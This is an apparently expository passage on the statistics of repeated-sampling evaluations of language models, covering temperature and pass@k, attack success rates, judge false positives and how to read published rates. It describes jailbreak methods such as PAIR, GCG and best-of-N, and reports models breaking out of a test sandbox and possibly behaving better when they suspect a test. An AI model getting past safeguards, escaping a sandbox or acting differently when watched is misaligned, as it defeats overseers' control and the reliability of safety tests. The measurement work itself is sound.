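With one attempt, T = 0 is best because raising the temperature lowers the success rate on easy prompts by twice as much as it raises the rate on hard ones. With ten attempts, nearly all the remaining failures at T = 0 are on hard prompts, so a higher temperature is better even though it lowers the success rate on easy prompts. As k grows further, the best temperature approaches 0.78, where both groups have a success rate of 36.7% per attempt. At any other temperature, one group has a lower rate, and for large k that group accounts for almost all the failures.

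Small changes to the numbers make the best temperature fall as k grows instead of rise. If a fifth of the prompts have a rate of 70% − 60% × T and the rest have a rate of 20% + 60% × T, the best temperature is 1 at k = 1, 0.97 at k = 2, 0.72 at k = 3 and 0.49 at k = 10, and it approaches 0.42 as k increases further. At T = 1, the rate is 80% in the larger group but only 10% in the smaller group, which had the higher rate at T = 0. More attempts give more weight to the prompts with low rates at the current temperature, and here lowering the temperature raises those rates.

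### Measured temperature profiles

Jeong's paper is purely theoretical. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) reports measurements of four open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (mathematics) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what story characters believe about each other's beliefs). Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz typically drew 1,500 responses to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

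For each question, they fitted a curve of success rate against temperature. For some questions, the success rate was 100% at T = 0 and declined as the temperature rose. For others, it started at zero, rose to a peak and fell again. Very few questions departed from this pattern, and most of those departures could have been chance, which suggests that each question has a single best temperature. The smooth curves are not themselves evidence of this, because the fitting method allows only one peak.

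The best single temperature for each benchmark usually rose with k:

| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
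| MATH-500, Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hi-ToM, GPT-OSS 20B | 1.125 | 1.275 | 1.5 | 1.575 |
| Hi-ToM, Mistral 7B | 1.425 | 1.575 | 1.8 | 1.875 |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.575 |

The best temperature was higher at k = 1,024 than at k = 1 in 10 of the 12 rows, and the same in the other two. The small dips, such as from 1.2 to 1.1, are probably noise, because neighboring temperatures had almost identical scores.

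Choosing the wrong temperature lowered the result much more for some models than for others. On LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B solved 18.6% of the questions with one attempt at T = 0.3 and 14.3% at T = 1. With 256 attempts, it solved 60.8% at T = 0.3 and 82.1% at T = 1. For GPT-OSS 20B, a temperature of 0.9 was within 0.2 points of the best result at every k from 1 to 512, so tuning the temperature to k would have added at most 0.2 points.

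The very high temperatures on Hi-ToM may partly reflect lucky guesses. Each question has 15 options, the grader accepts the first valid option in the response, and the study kept only questions that the model rarely answered correctly. On all three benchmarks, the study also excluded questions whose success rate stayed below 0.1% at every temperature, so the results don't cover the very low rates that matter most in safety tests.

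Orly and colleagues also tested whether harder questions need higher temperatures. When they gave harder questions slightly more weight, the best temperature rose or stayed the same in all 132 combinations of benchmark, model and k. But the pattern was much less reliable for real subsets of the benchmarks, such as particular subjects or difficulty levels. Of the 1,526 cases where a subset differed from its full benchmark in both typical difficulty and best temperature, the temperature differed in the expected direction in only 807, or 53%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a harder set of prompts needs a higher temperature.

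### Mixing temperatures

If different prompts have different best temperatures, an evaluator could divide the k attempts among several temperatures. The probability that every attempt on a prompt fails is then the product of the attempts' individual failure probabilities. Orly and colleagues averaged this product over the questions and calculated which division minimized the average.

The best mix of temperatures was up to about 10% better than any one temperature used for every k, but most of this advantage disappeared when the single temperature was tuned to k. On LiveCodeBench, for k up to 512, the best mix never beat the best single temperature by more than half a percentage point when both were chosen and scored on the same questions.

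Mixing temperatures gains so little because it leaves fewer attempts at each one. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of question, each with a 1% success rate at its own best temperature and 0% at the other's. Splitting 100 attempts evenly between the two temperatures solves 39.5% of the questions. A compromise temperature with a 0.7% success rate for both kinds solves 50.5%, because all 100 attempts have a chance of success on every question. If the compromise rate is only 0.3%, it solves 26.0%, and splitting is better. When rates are low, splitting is better only if a question's best rate is more than twice its rate at the compromise temperature.

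The temperatures that suited different questions usually overlapped enough for a compromise to work. On Hi-ToM, each difficulty level had a temperature at which at least 83% of the questions reached at least half their best rate. The overlap was smaller among the hardest MATH-500 questions, where the lowest such share was between 33% and 67%, depending on the model.

The earlier paper *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about mixing temperatures. It tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, with 1,024 responses per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one response at T = 0. A question counted as solved if any response was correct. Mixing temperatures raised the share of questions solved by an average of 7.3 percentage points over 1,024 responses at T = 0.6. But the mixture used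 12 times as many responses, and T = 0.6 was a fixed default, not tuned to k.

They checked whether the extra responses alone could explain the gain. With 13,312 responses per problem at a single temperature, Qwen3-4B solved no more of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than with 1,024, once they discounted correct answers with invalid reasoning. Mixing temperatures added two problems, or 6.67 points. This suggests that mixing can help even when the total number of responses is the same, but the check covered only one model and one contest. In the main results, this model's gain over T = 0.6 on this contest was twice as large, at 13.3 points.

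Wu and colleagues conclude that some hard questions are solvable at one temperature but not at another. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. This is weak evidence, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 attempts would still contain no successes 13.5% of the time.

The two studies mostly made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues added attempts at new temperatures, while Orly and colleagues divided a fixed number of attempts among temperatures. The second comparison is more relevant to choosing settings at a given k. An even spread over many temperatures is still a reasonable fallback for large k when tuning is impractical. At k = 1,024, the best single temperature solved between 0.2% fewer and 8.9% more questions than an even spread. At k = 1, the spread can do much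 worse. For Qwen3-8B on Hi-ToM, it solved less than half as many questions as the best single temperature.

### Consequences for rare harmful behavior

These measurements all come from solving tasks, so applying them to harmful behavior is an inference. The arithmetic is the same for any behavior, but the temperature that maximizes the result changes with k only if temperature affects some harmful requests differently enough from others. If it does, no single temperature is the worst case for every k.

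As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model gives harmful answers to a tenth of the requests in a test set 40% of the time at T = 0.7 and 20% of the time at T = 1. For the other requests, the rates are 0.01% at T = 0.7 and 0.1% at T = 1. The attack success rates are then:

| k | ASR@k at T = 0.7 | ASR@k at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 18.6% |
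| 1,000 | 18.6% | 66.9% |

An evaluator who looked for the temperature with the highest attack success rate using one or ten samples per request would choose T = 0.7. At k = 1,000, the attack success rate at that temperature is less than a third of the rate at T = 1. But for an attacker who wants one particular harmful answer, the best temperature is the same for every k.

Changing the temperature can also reverse which of two models has the higher rate, even on a single prompt. Suppose both produce a certain harmful text 0.1% of the time at T = 1, the first through one unlikely token and the second through 100 likely tokens in a row. Lowering the temperature then gives the second model the higher rate, and raising it gives the first the higher rate. This reversal does not depend on k, but with a set of prompts, the ranking can depend on both temperature and k.

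Testing several temperatures and keeping the highest result reduces the risk of missing the worst case, but it biases the estimate upward. If the true rate is 0.2% at all five temperatures tested, and the evaluator draws 1,000 samples at each, the highest of the five counts will average 3.7 hits instead of 2. The apparent worst-case rate will then be nearly twice the true one on average. Measuring the rate again with new samples at the chosen temperature removes this bias.

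## What counts as an attempt and as a success

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that the attempts are independent draws and that the judge's verdicts are all correct. A test understates what a persistent attacker could achieve if its attempts are copies of each other, and can greatly overstate it if the judge sometimes flags safe responses.

### Identical responses are one attempt

A system that always returns the same response to the same prompt gives an attacker only one attempt per prompt, however often they repeat it. Suppose 1% of a model's responses to each request are harmful. With 100 independent samples per request, about 63% of requests produce at least one harmful response. If the test software instead draws one response per request and copies it 100 times, the figure is 1%. The log still has 100 entries per request, so an evaluator who enters n = 100 into the usual formulas also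 gets intervals that are far too narrow.

This problem occurred in the early test by Zhang and colleagues, which used a fixed disguise, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Every stored response was a genuine model output, so reading the log would not have revealed the problem. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all their experiments. As a check, they now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and taking the median over the requests. In their main results, this median is between 0.97 and 1.00.

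Zhang and colleagues advise treating a low value as a warning rather than an error, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same canned refusal each time. Even without a filter, a model that refuses in the same words 99.9% of the time can give 1,000 independent responses with only two or three distinct texts. A high value doesn't prove independence, since rounding noise at temperature zero can change the wording without changing the outcome. The evaluator also needs to check the temperature, the seed and any caching.

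A response cache stores an answer and returns it when the same prompt arrives again. If 100 requests trigger only 20 new draws, k is effectively 20. Prompt caching, by contrast, reuses the computation for the prompt but still draws a new response, so the attempts stay independent. Cached copies are a flaw in the test only if real users would get fresh responses. If the deployed product also caches its answers, resending a prompt is useless to an attacker, and a test with the cache on correctly reflects this.

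### Attempts that affect each other

A more general formula covers attempts that are not independent. Let h₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first failed, and so on. The at-least-once rate is then

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k)

With independent attempts at one prompt, every h equals p. An attacker who learns from refusals makes h rise, while a system that becomes more suspicious after each refusal makes it fall. In each of these hypothetical cases, the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success:

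| Chance of success after each failure | At least once in 10 | At least once in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Rises by 0.1 percentage points | 5.4% | 72.7% |
| Halves | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A single-attempt test would give the same result for all three.

Repeating a request within one conversation can lower or raise h, because the earlier refusals stay in the model's context and may encourage another refusal or give the attacker something to argue against. Starting a new conversation for each attempt removes this influence. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) likewise has the judge assess each response in a fresh context, so that one verdict can't influence the next.

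Attacks that adapt to the target's responses need a different test design. In PAIR, for example, a second model rewrites the request after seeing the target's response, so the attempts are not independent and the unbiased estimator does not apply. The evaluator has to restart the whole attack several times and record how often a complete run succeeds.

Even the number of attempts can be ambiguous. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists how common attacks use their computation. The GCG attack adjusts its prompt over hundreds of steps and then draws one response, and drawing that response takes less than 0.01% of the attack's computation. A best-of-N attack makes no such adjustments and draws up to 10,000 responses. Counting the GCG attack as "one attempt" is correct as a count of responses but reflects little of the computation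 involved. The judge can also see fewer attempts than the attacker makes. The version of PAIR in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* drew up to nine responses from the target but chose its final answer from only three.

### Test cases are not attempts

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a more basic counting error. The error is to run a coding agent once, test its program with several unit tests, and enter the number of tests as n and the number passed as c in the pass@k formula. Their paper, *Beyond Pass@k*, has the same main title as the one that defines Cover@τ.

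In their example, two agents each submit one program that passes 40% of its tests. The first passes 4 of 10, so the misused formula gives a pass@5 of

1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 97.6%

The second program passes 2 of 5 tests. The only possible group of five tests includes both passes, so the program's score is 100%. Yet both programs fail their task. Each agent has made one unsuccessful attempt, which gives a pass@1 of 0% and no estimate of pass@5.

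Tests of one program are not independent, because a single bug can make many of them fail. Pass@k is also the wrong formula for them, because it gives the chance of at least one success, and a program normally has to pass every test.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on simulated agents, with eight runs on each of ten tasks. The misused formula gave average scores of 96% to 98% at k = 5, while counting complete runs gave 0% to 12.5%. The gap's size depends on the simulation, and the faulty calculation was in their own evaluation framework, so the experiment doesn't show how common the mistake is elsewhere. They also ran a real agent once on each of five repository tasks. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but completed only one task.

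### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in k responses is 1 − 0.995^k. The table compares this model with one that gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time, assuming the judge flags every harmful response.

| k | Flagged at least once, no harmful responses | Truly harmful at least once, p = 0.1% | Flagged at least once, p = 0.1% |
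|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.5% | 45.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 63.2% | 99.8% |

At k = 1,000, the perfectly safe model scores 99.3% and the other model scores 99.8%, so the scores depend much more on the judge's false positives than on how the models behave.

The same judge error adds about half a percentage point to a per-sample rate, however many responses the evaluator draws. A true rate of 20% would be measured as 20.4%, which hardly matters, but a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as 0.6%, six times the true value.

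False negatives have a milder effect than false positives. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses halves the measured per-sample rate, which lowers the at-least-once rate roughly as much as halving the number of attempts would. At p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, the measured at-least-once rate would be 39% instead of 63%, and more attempts would raise it back to 63%.

The 39% and 99% for the safe model are the worst case for an average false-positive rate of 0.5%, because they assume the same false-positive rate on every prompt, and equal rates give the highest at-least-once rate. If all the errors came from one prompt in 200 that the judge always flags, the false at-least-once rate would be 0.5% at every k, and real judges are somewhere between these two cases.

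Asking the judge several times helps if its errors are random. *Probabilistic Guarantees* suggests taking a majority vote. With three independent votes, a false-positive rate of 0.5% falls to about 0.0075%, and the false at-least-once rate at k = 1,000 falls from 99.3% to 7.2%. Voting does not help if the judge misclassifies a particular response in the same way every time. Using different judges helps only partly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared safety judges with human labels, found several requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

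### Correcting for the judge

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If q is the share of all responses that it flags, then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

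Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% flags 60 of 10,000 responses, so q is 0.6%. The corrected rate is 0.001/0.895, or 0.11%.

Random variation in the 60 flags alone gives this estimate a 95% interval of about −0.06% to 0.28%, so the data are compatible with no harmful responses. The specificity is also uncertain. If it comes from 2,000 safe responses, ten of which the judge wrongly flagged, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.92%. With the same 60 flags, the estimated harmful rate would be 0.40% at the low end of that range and negative at the high end.

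When harmful responses are rarer than false flags, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 76,000 labeled safe responses. Labeling that many responses would take far more work than having people check the 60 flags.

The correction also applies only to single responses. An evaluator can't use ASR@k as q in it, because the false-positive rate for a batch of 100 responses is 39.4%, not 0.5%. For a judge that catches every harmful response and has the same false-positive rate f on every prompt, the true miss rate is the measured one divided by (1 − f)^k. At k = 1,000 and f = 0.5%, this division multiplies any error in the measured miss rate by 150.

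The false-positive rate varies from prompt to prompt. Biroli estimated a single rate of about 0.3% for one judge, Granite Guardian. On the 20 hardest requests, however, the judge flagged about 1.4% of responses, and almost all of those flags were false. At that rate, a request with no harmful responses has a 76% chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts. Correcting for the average false-positive rate therefore fails for the hardest requests, which determine where an attack success curve ends.

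### Comparing judges with people

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8 and drew 100 responses to each. Four ways of judging gave these shares of requests with at least one success:

| Method | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
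| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Model judge (Qwen3 30B) | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Some of the responses it accepted were incoherent text with a few words from the request. In the same paper's test of attacks that translate requests into less common languages, the success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by the model judge. For one target model, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

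Two judges can produce different success rates without either making a mistake, since they may define success differently. "Did not refuse", "gave some relevant information" and "gave instructions that someone could use" are three different behaviors, each with its own per-sample rate. To measure a judge's error, people have to grade individual responses by a single definition.

Biroli checked the judges against human labels on 500 responses from a run of 4 million, leaving out 37 unclear cases. The labelers did not see the judges' verdicts, and they counted a response as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in degraded form. In results reweighted to match the full run, they upheld 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. When both judges flagged a response, the labelers upheld 88%.

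HarmBench, the stricter judge, caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, while Granite Guardian caught 85%. People also found 3 harmful responses among 96 that both judges had passed. Both judges passed 3.8 million responses in all, so the same rate would mean roughly 120,000 missed cases, about four times as many as the two judges caught together. The true harmful rate would then be around 3.7%, with a range of very roughly 2% to 9%. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4%, so its per-sample rate may be about right even though six in seven of its flags are wrong, because its false flags and misses happen to offset each other. They can't offset each other in the same way for a request whose only flag is false.

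*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open models. A judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of the responses as harmful, and people agreed on 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset. Because that subset contained only responses StrongREJECT had flagged, we can infer little from the result about the four judges' accuracy on ordinary refusals.

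In one comparison in that paper, the best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. The correction multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed. This is reasonable if each request has one flagged response, but it lowers the rate too much if a request has several, because the attack needs only one real success. The correction may therefore explain part of best-of-N's drop in the ranking.

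Beyer and colleagues also had people check StrongREJECT's flags, and the checkers upheld 54% to 59% of them. Even if both groups labeled accurately, the difference from 22% could come from how common harmful responses were in each sample. If a judge catches every harmful response and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, 96% of its flags are correct when one in ten responses is harmful, but only 17% are correct when one in a thousand is. Researchers therefore can't use the share of flags upheld for a strong attack to correct the results of a weak one.

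### Real failures among the flags

Repeated sampling also finds real failures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, all three automated methods reported no successes when Llama 2 gave one response to each of 50 requests. When it gave 100 responses to each, a manual review found successes on about 42% of the requests. That review was informal and relied on one author's judgment, but judge error can't explain the whole increase.

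Biroli's data also support the defense. After 10,000 varied attempts per request on the same small model, Granite Guardian had flagged at least one response to each of the 400 requests. When both judges had to agree, 361 requests still had a success, although only a tiny share of responses counted. People upheld 88% of such flags, so most of these successes are probably real.

Beyer and colleagues tested the objection by checking 400 flagged responses. They paid special attention to runs in which only one of the k responses was flagged, since one wrong flag could make such a run a false success. People agreed with 54% of these lone flags and 59% of flags on single greedy responses. The corrected rates for 50 attempts still barely fell, because most successful runs contained several flagged responses and only one flag had to be correct. For example, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B went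 from 65% to 62%.

This correction has two problems. The corrected single-response rates are about 79% of the originals, not 59% as the text implies, so the calculation may have used a different figure. The method also treats the flags on one request as independently right or wrong. If each flag has a 54% chance of being real, five flags make at least one real success almost certain. But many flags on one request can all be the same mistake. On Biroli's 20 hardest requests, people upheld only 2 of 97 flags that came from Granite Guardian alone.

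People can review the flagged responses to determine whether each request produced a harmful one. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses to each of 100 requests, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the model gives no harmful responses, reviewers will have about 500 flags to read and should reject them all, so the measured at-least-once rate falls from 99% to zero. If the true harmful rate is 0.1%, there will be about 600 flags, and reviewers should uphold at least one on roughly 63 requests. Either way, they read less than 1% of the 100,000 responses. The number of upheld responses per request can then serve as c in the unbiased estimator.

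In their manual review of best-of-N results, Hughes and colleagues counted a flagged response as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. They had noticed that the judge tended to flag responses that restated the request, were very short, or tried to decode the scrambled text. To keep the attack from stopping on these, they ignored responses that had 50 words or fewer, differed from the request by eight words or fewer, or contained certain telltale phrases.

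Some false flags still got through, and each ended the attack on its request. When a reviewer rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken even though a later attempt might have worked. Hughes and colleagues say that this made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off misleadingly. If the true rate were 0.1% and the false-positive rate 0.5%, for example, the first flag would be real only 17% of the time, so an attack that stopped there would appear to fail on 83% of such requests, however many attempts it was allowed. Resuming sampling after a rejected flag avoids this problem, as does drawing a fixed number of responses and reviewing all the flags afterwards.

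Reviewers also make mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of flags. If a reviewer wrongly upholds 5% of false flags and a request has five of them, the chance of a false success is 23%. Having a second person read every upheld response reduces this chance and adds little work, because few responses are upheld. Reviewing only flagged responses can't find what the judge missed, so the result is a lower bound unless people also read a random sample of unflagged responses. A few hundred may be enough for a common failure, but if one unflagged response in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none.

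## Reading and reporting published rates

A published percentage may be a share of responses, test scenarios, whole conversations or people. To convert it into another rate, a reader needs to know which of these it counts, how many attempts each one includes, and how occurrences of the behavior are spread among them.

### Scenarios, completions and people

Anthropic tested its November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that had been deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

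If each scenario ran once, 3.1% is the average per-sample rate. If each ran ten times and was counted when at least one run broke the rules, 3.1% is an at-least-once rate with k = 10. The average per-sample rate could then be anything from 0.31%, if one run in each affected scenario broke the rules, to 3.1%, if all ten did.

If the scenarios are a random sample from a larger pool, 100 new ones tested in the same way have a 95.7% chance (1 − 0.969^100) of including at least one in which the model breaks out. This holds whether the breakouts are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many. Calculating the chance that one particular scenario goes wrong at least once in 100 runs requires the counts for each scenario. If the same 3.1% of scenarios go wrong every time, running each scenario 100 times would still produce breakouts in only 3.1% of them.

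The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably not meaningful. If the two models were tested on separate scenarios, each would need about 60,000 for a gap that small to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Fewer would be enough if both models were tested on the same scenarios and tended to fail on the same ones. The gap between these models and Mythos 5 would be clear with 100 scenarios per model.

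Rates from real use usually have a different unit. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and described it as aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at an independent goal. A completion is a single response, and an agent can produce hundreds in one session. If sessions average 200 completions, there are fewer than 0.02 detected incidents per session on average, so fewer than 2% of sessions contain one. This bound holds even if incidents aren't independent, because the share of sessions with an incident can't exceed the average number of incidents per session.

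The share of sessions affected could also be far below 2%. A million completions would make up 5,000 such sessions, and 100 incidents among them could come from 100 different sessions (2%) or from a single session in which the model kept trying (0.02%). The share of sessions or users affected therefore depends on how the incidents cluster. The limit also covers only incidents the monitoring caught.

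A rate can also depend on a judge's threshold. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card, where 43% of transcripts from an automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A judge model gives a score of 6 or more when evidence from inside the tested model links its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the awareness affected nothing, and a score of 1 means there is no sign of awareness.

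At least 43% of the transcripts therefore showed some sign of awareness. Knowing how many of the other 57% showed none requires the share that scored exactly 1. cheema also objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness changes the model's behavior. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, rates such as the 3.1% understate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, and they can't be corrected until someone measures the effect.

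Some published percentages are calculated only from failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 63% of the failed runs contained contrary evidence that no agent acted on. But a reader can't infer how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because the sample has no successful runs.

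Results reported as "x of y" need the same care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's finding that 13 of 16 participants (81%) in a biology exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The exact 95% interval is 54% to 96%, which is probably too narrow because people who worked in the same team may share an opinion. Each data point is a person's judgment, so 81% is not the model's success rate, and raising it to a power would be meaningless.

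### Working backwards from pass@1 and pass^k

Agent benchmarks increasingly publish both an average success rate and an all-k rate, which let readers make more conversions together than either does alone. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 284 tasks with three trials each. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, had a pass@1 of 43.49% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. The paper also defines pass@3 but shows its values only in a chart.

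The two printed figures put pass@3 between 50.6% and 72.1%. Three trials at 43.49% give an average of 1.305 successes per task. The 29.2% of tasks that passed all three times contribute 0.876 of that, so the other 0.429 must come from tasks that passed once or twice. If those tasks all passed once, they make up 42.9% of the total, which gives the upper bound. If they all passed twice, they make up 21.4%, which gives the lower bound.

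Putting the average into 1 − (1 − p)^3 gives 82%, which is outside the possible range. Calculating pass@3 also requires the number of tasks that passed exactly once. Without that number, it can be unclear which of two models has the higher pass@3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on pass@1 (31.63% vs. 34.93%) and pass^3 (14.4% vs. 22.9%), but its pass@3 could be anywhere from 40% to 66%, and Opus 4.6's could be anywhere from 41% to 59%.

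The range of possible pass@k values widens as k grows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53% for Claude Opus 5, with 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. By the same arithmetic, pass@20 could be anywhere from 67.5% to 100%.

Raising the average to the power k fails just as badly:

| Model | k | Pass@1 | Measured pass^k | Pass@1 to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
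| GPT-5.4 (coding) | 3 | 43.49% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (business tasks) | 20 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 (business tasks) | 20 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 0.001% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (business tasks) | 20 | 51.70% | 10.93% | 0.0002% |

Qwen3.8-27B also has a pass@20 of 89.35%, so it failed 10.65% of the tasks every time, passed 10.93% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 78.4%. Opus 5's pass@1 is 15 points higher, but it completed more than four times as many tasks without a failure.

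Converting a k-run rate to a per-run rate is no safer than the reverse. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of them and all ten times on about 36%. The paper's three-run baseline for this agent is 57.6%, but taking the tenth root of 36% gives a per-run success rate of 90%, and solving 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 78% gives 14%. The two figures do imply that 42% of the tasks had mixed results, so the average success rate over the ten runs was between 40% and 74%.

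The margin of error also depends on whether the claim covers new tasks or only the ones tested. Raghavendra and colleagues give ±3.3 points for GPT-5.4's pass@1, treating all the trials as independent, but the three trials at each task tend to give the same result. The published figures imply a margin of 4.5 to 5.2 points for a claim about new tasks of the same kind, and 1.8 to 2.5 points for a claim about these 284 tasks only.

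### Which figure should lead

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses to a harmful request and one of them is harmful. "0.1% of responses" and "found within 1,000 tries" would both be accurate headlines, but they leave very different impressions.

Someone who worries about understated risk will want the at-least-once-in-k rate, because a person who wants a harmful answer will keep asking and can share it with others once they get it. A rate averaged over many requests also doesn't show whether the harmful answers all came from one request or from many.

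Someone worried that at-least-once rates cause undue alarm might object that whoever writes the headline chooses k. "Found within 1,000 tries" is true whether one response was harmful or 50 were. An at-least-once rate at large k can also hide progress. For example, cutting the per-sample rate from 0.1% to 0.01% leaves the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries above 99.99%, though ordinary users would see a tenth as many harmful answers.

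A single hit gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate, which neither headline shows. The 95% interval for the per-sample rate runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the chance of another hit in the next 1,000 tries could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.6%.

A report should lead with the at-least-once-in-k rate where one success is enough, with k based on how many attempts an attacker could realistically make, and with the per-sample rate where the harm adds up over ordinary use. In both cases, it should give the other rate alongside. The evaluator should set both k and the level that would count as too high before seeing the results, so that neither side can pick the most convenient value afterwards. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's biology results keep rising without any clear statement of what number would have triggered the next safety threshold.

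A developer should also report the same kind of rate for skills and harms. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that pass@k rewards an agent for a single success and so doesn't measure reliability. A company that leads with pass@k for skills and the per-sample rate for harms has chosen the figure that makes its model look better in each case.

Relative changes give writers even more choice in how to present a result. Pogorelec reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the model with stricter safeguards, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. That could mean a fall from 10% to 4.5% of requests, or from 0.1% to 0.045%. In a test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. Pogorelec calls this a 10.2% relative increase, but it also means Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities.

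### What to report

A published rate is much easier to check and convert if it comes with these details:

- The counts c and n for each prompt. If *SWE Atlas* had printed how many tasks each agent passed zero, one, two and three times, nobody would have to settle for a pass@3 of "51% to 72%".
- The value of k, and what counts as an attempt. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a provider's content filter had crashed the run, after which the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. Counting those as the agent's own answers mixes crashes with mistakes.
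- Whether attempts share a prompt or anything else. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 has a different meaning if each scenario ran once or ten times. For agents, the starting conditions matter too: *One Success Isn't Reliability* resets the database before every attempt, so a refund issued in one run can't affect the next.
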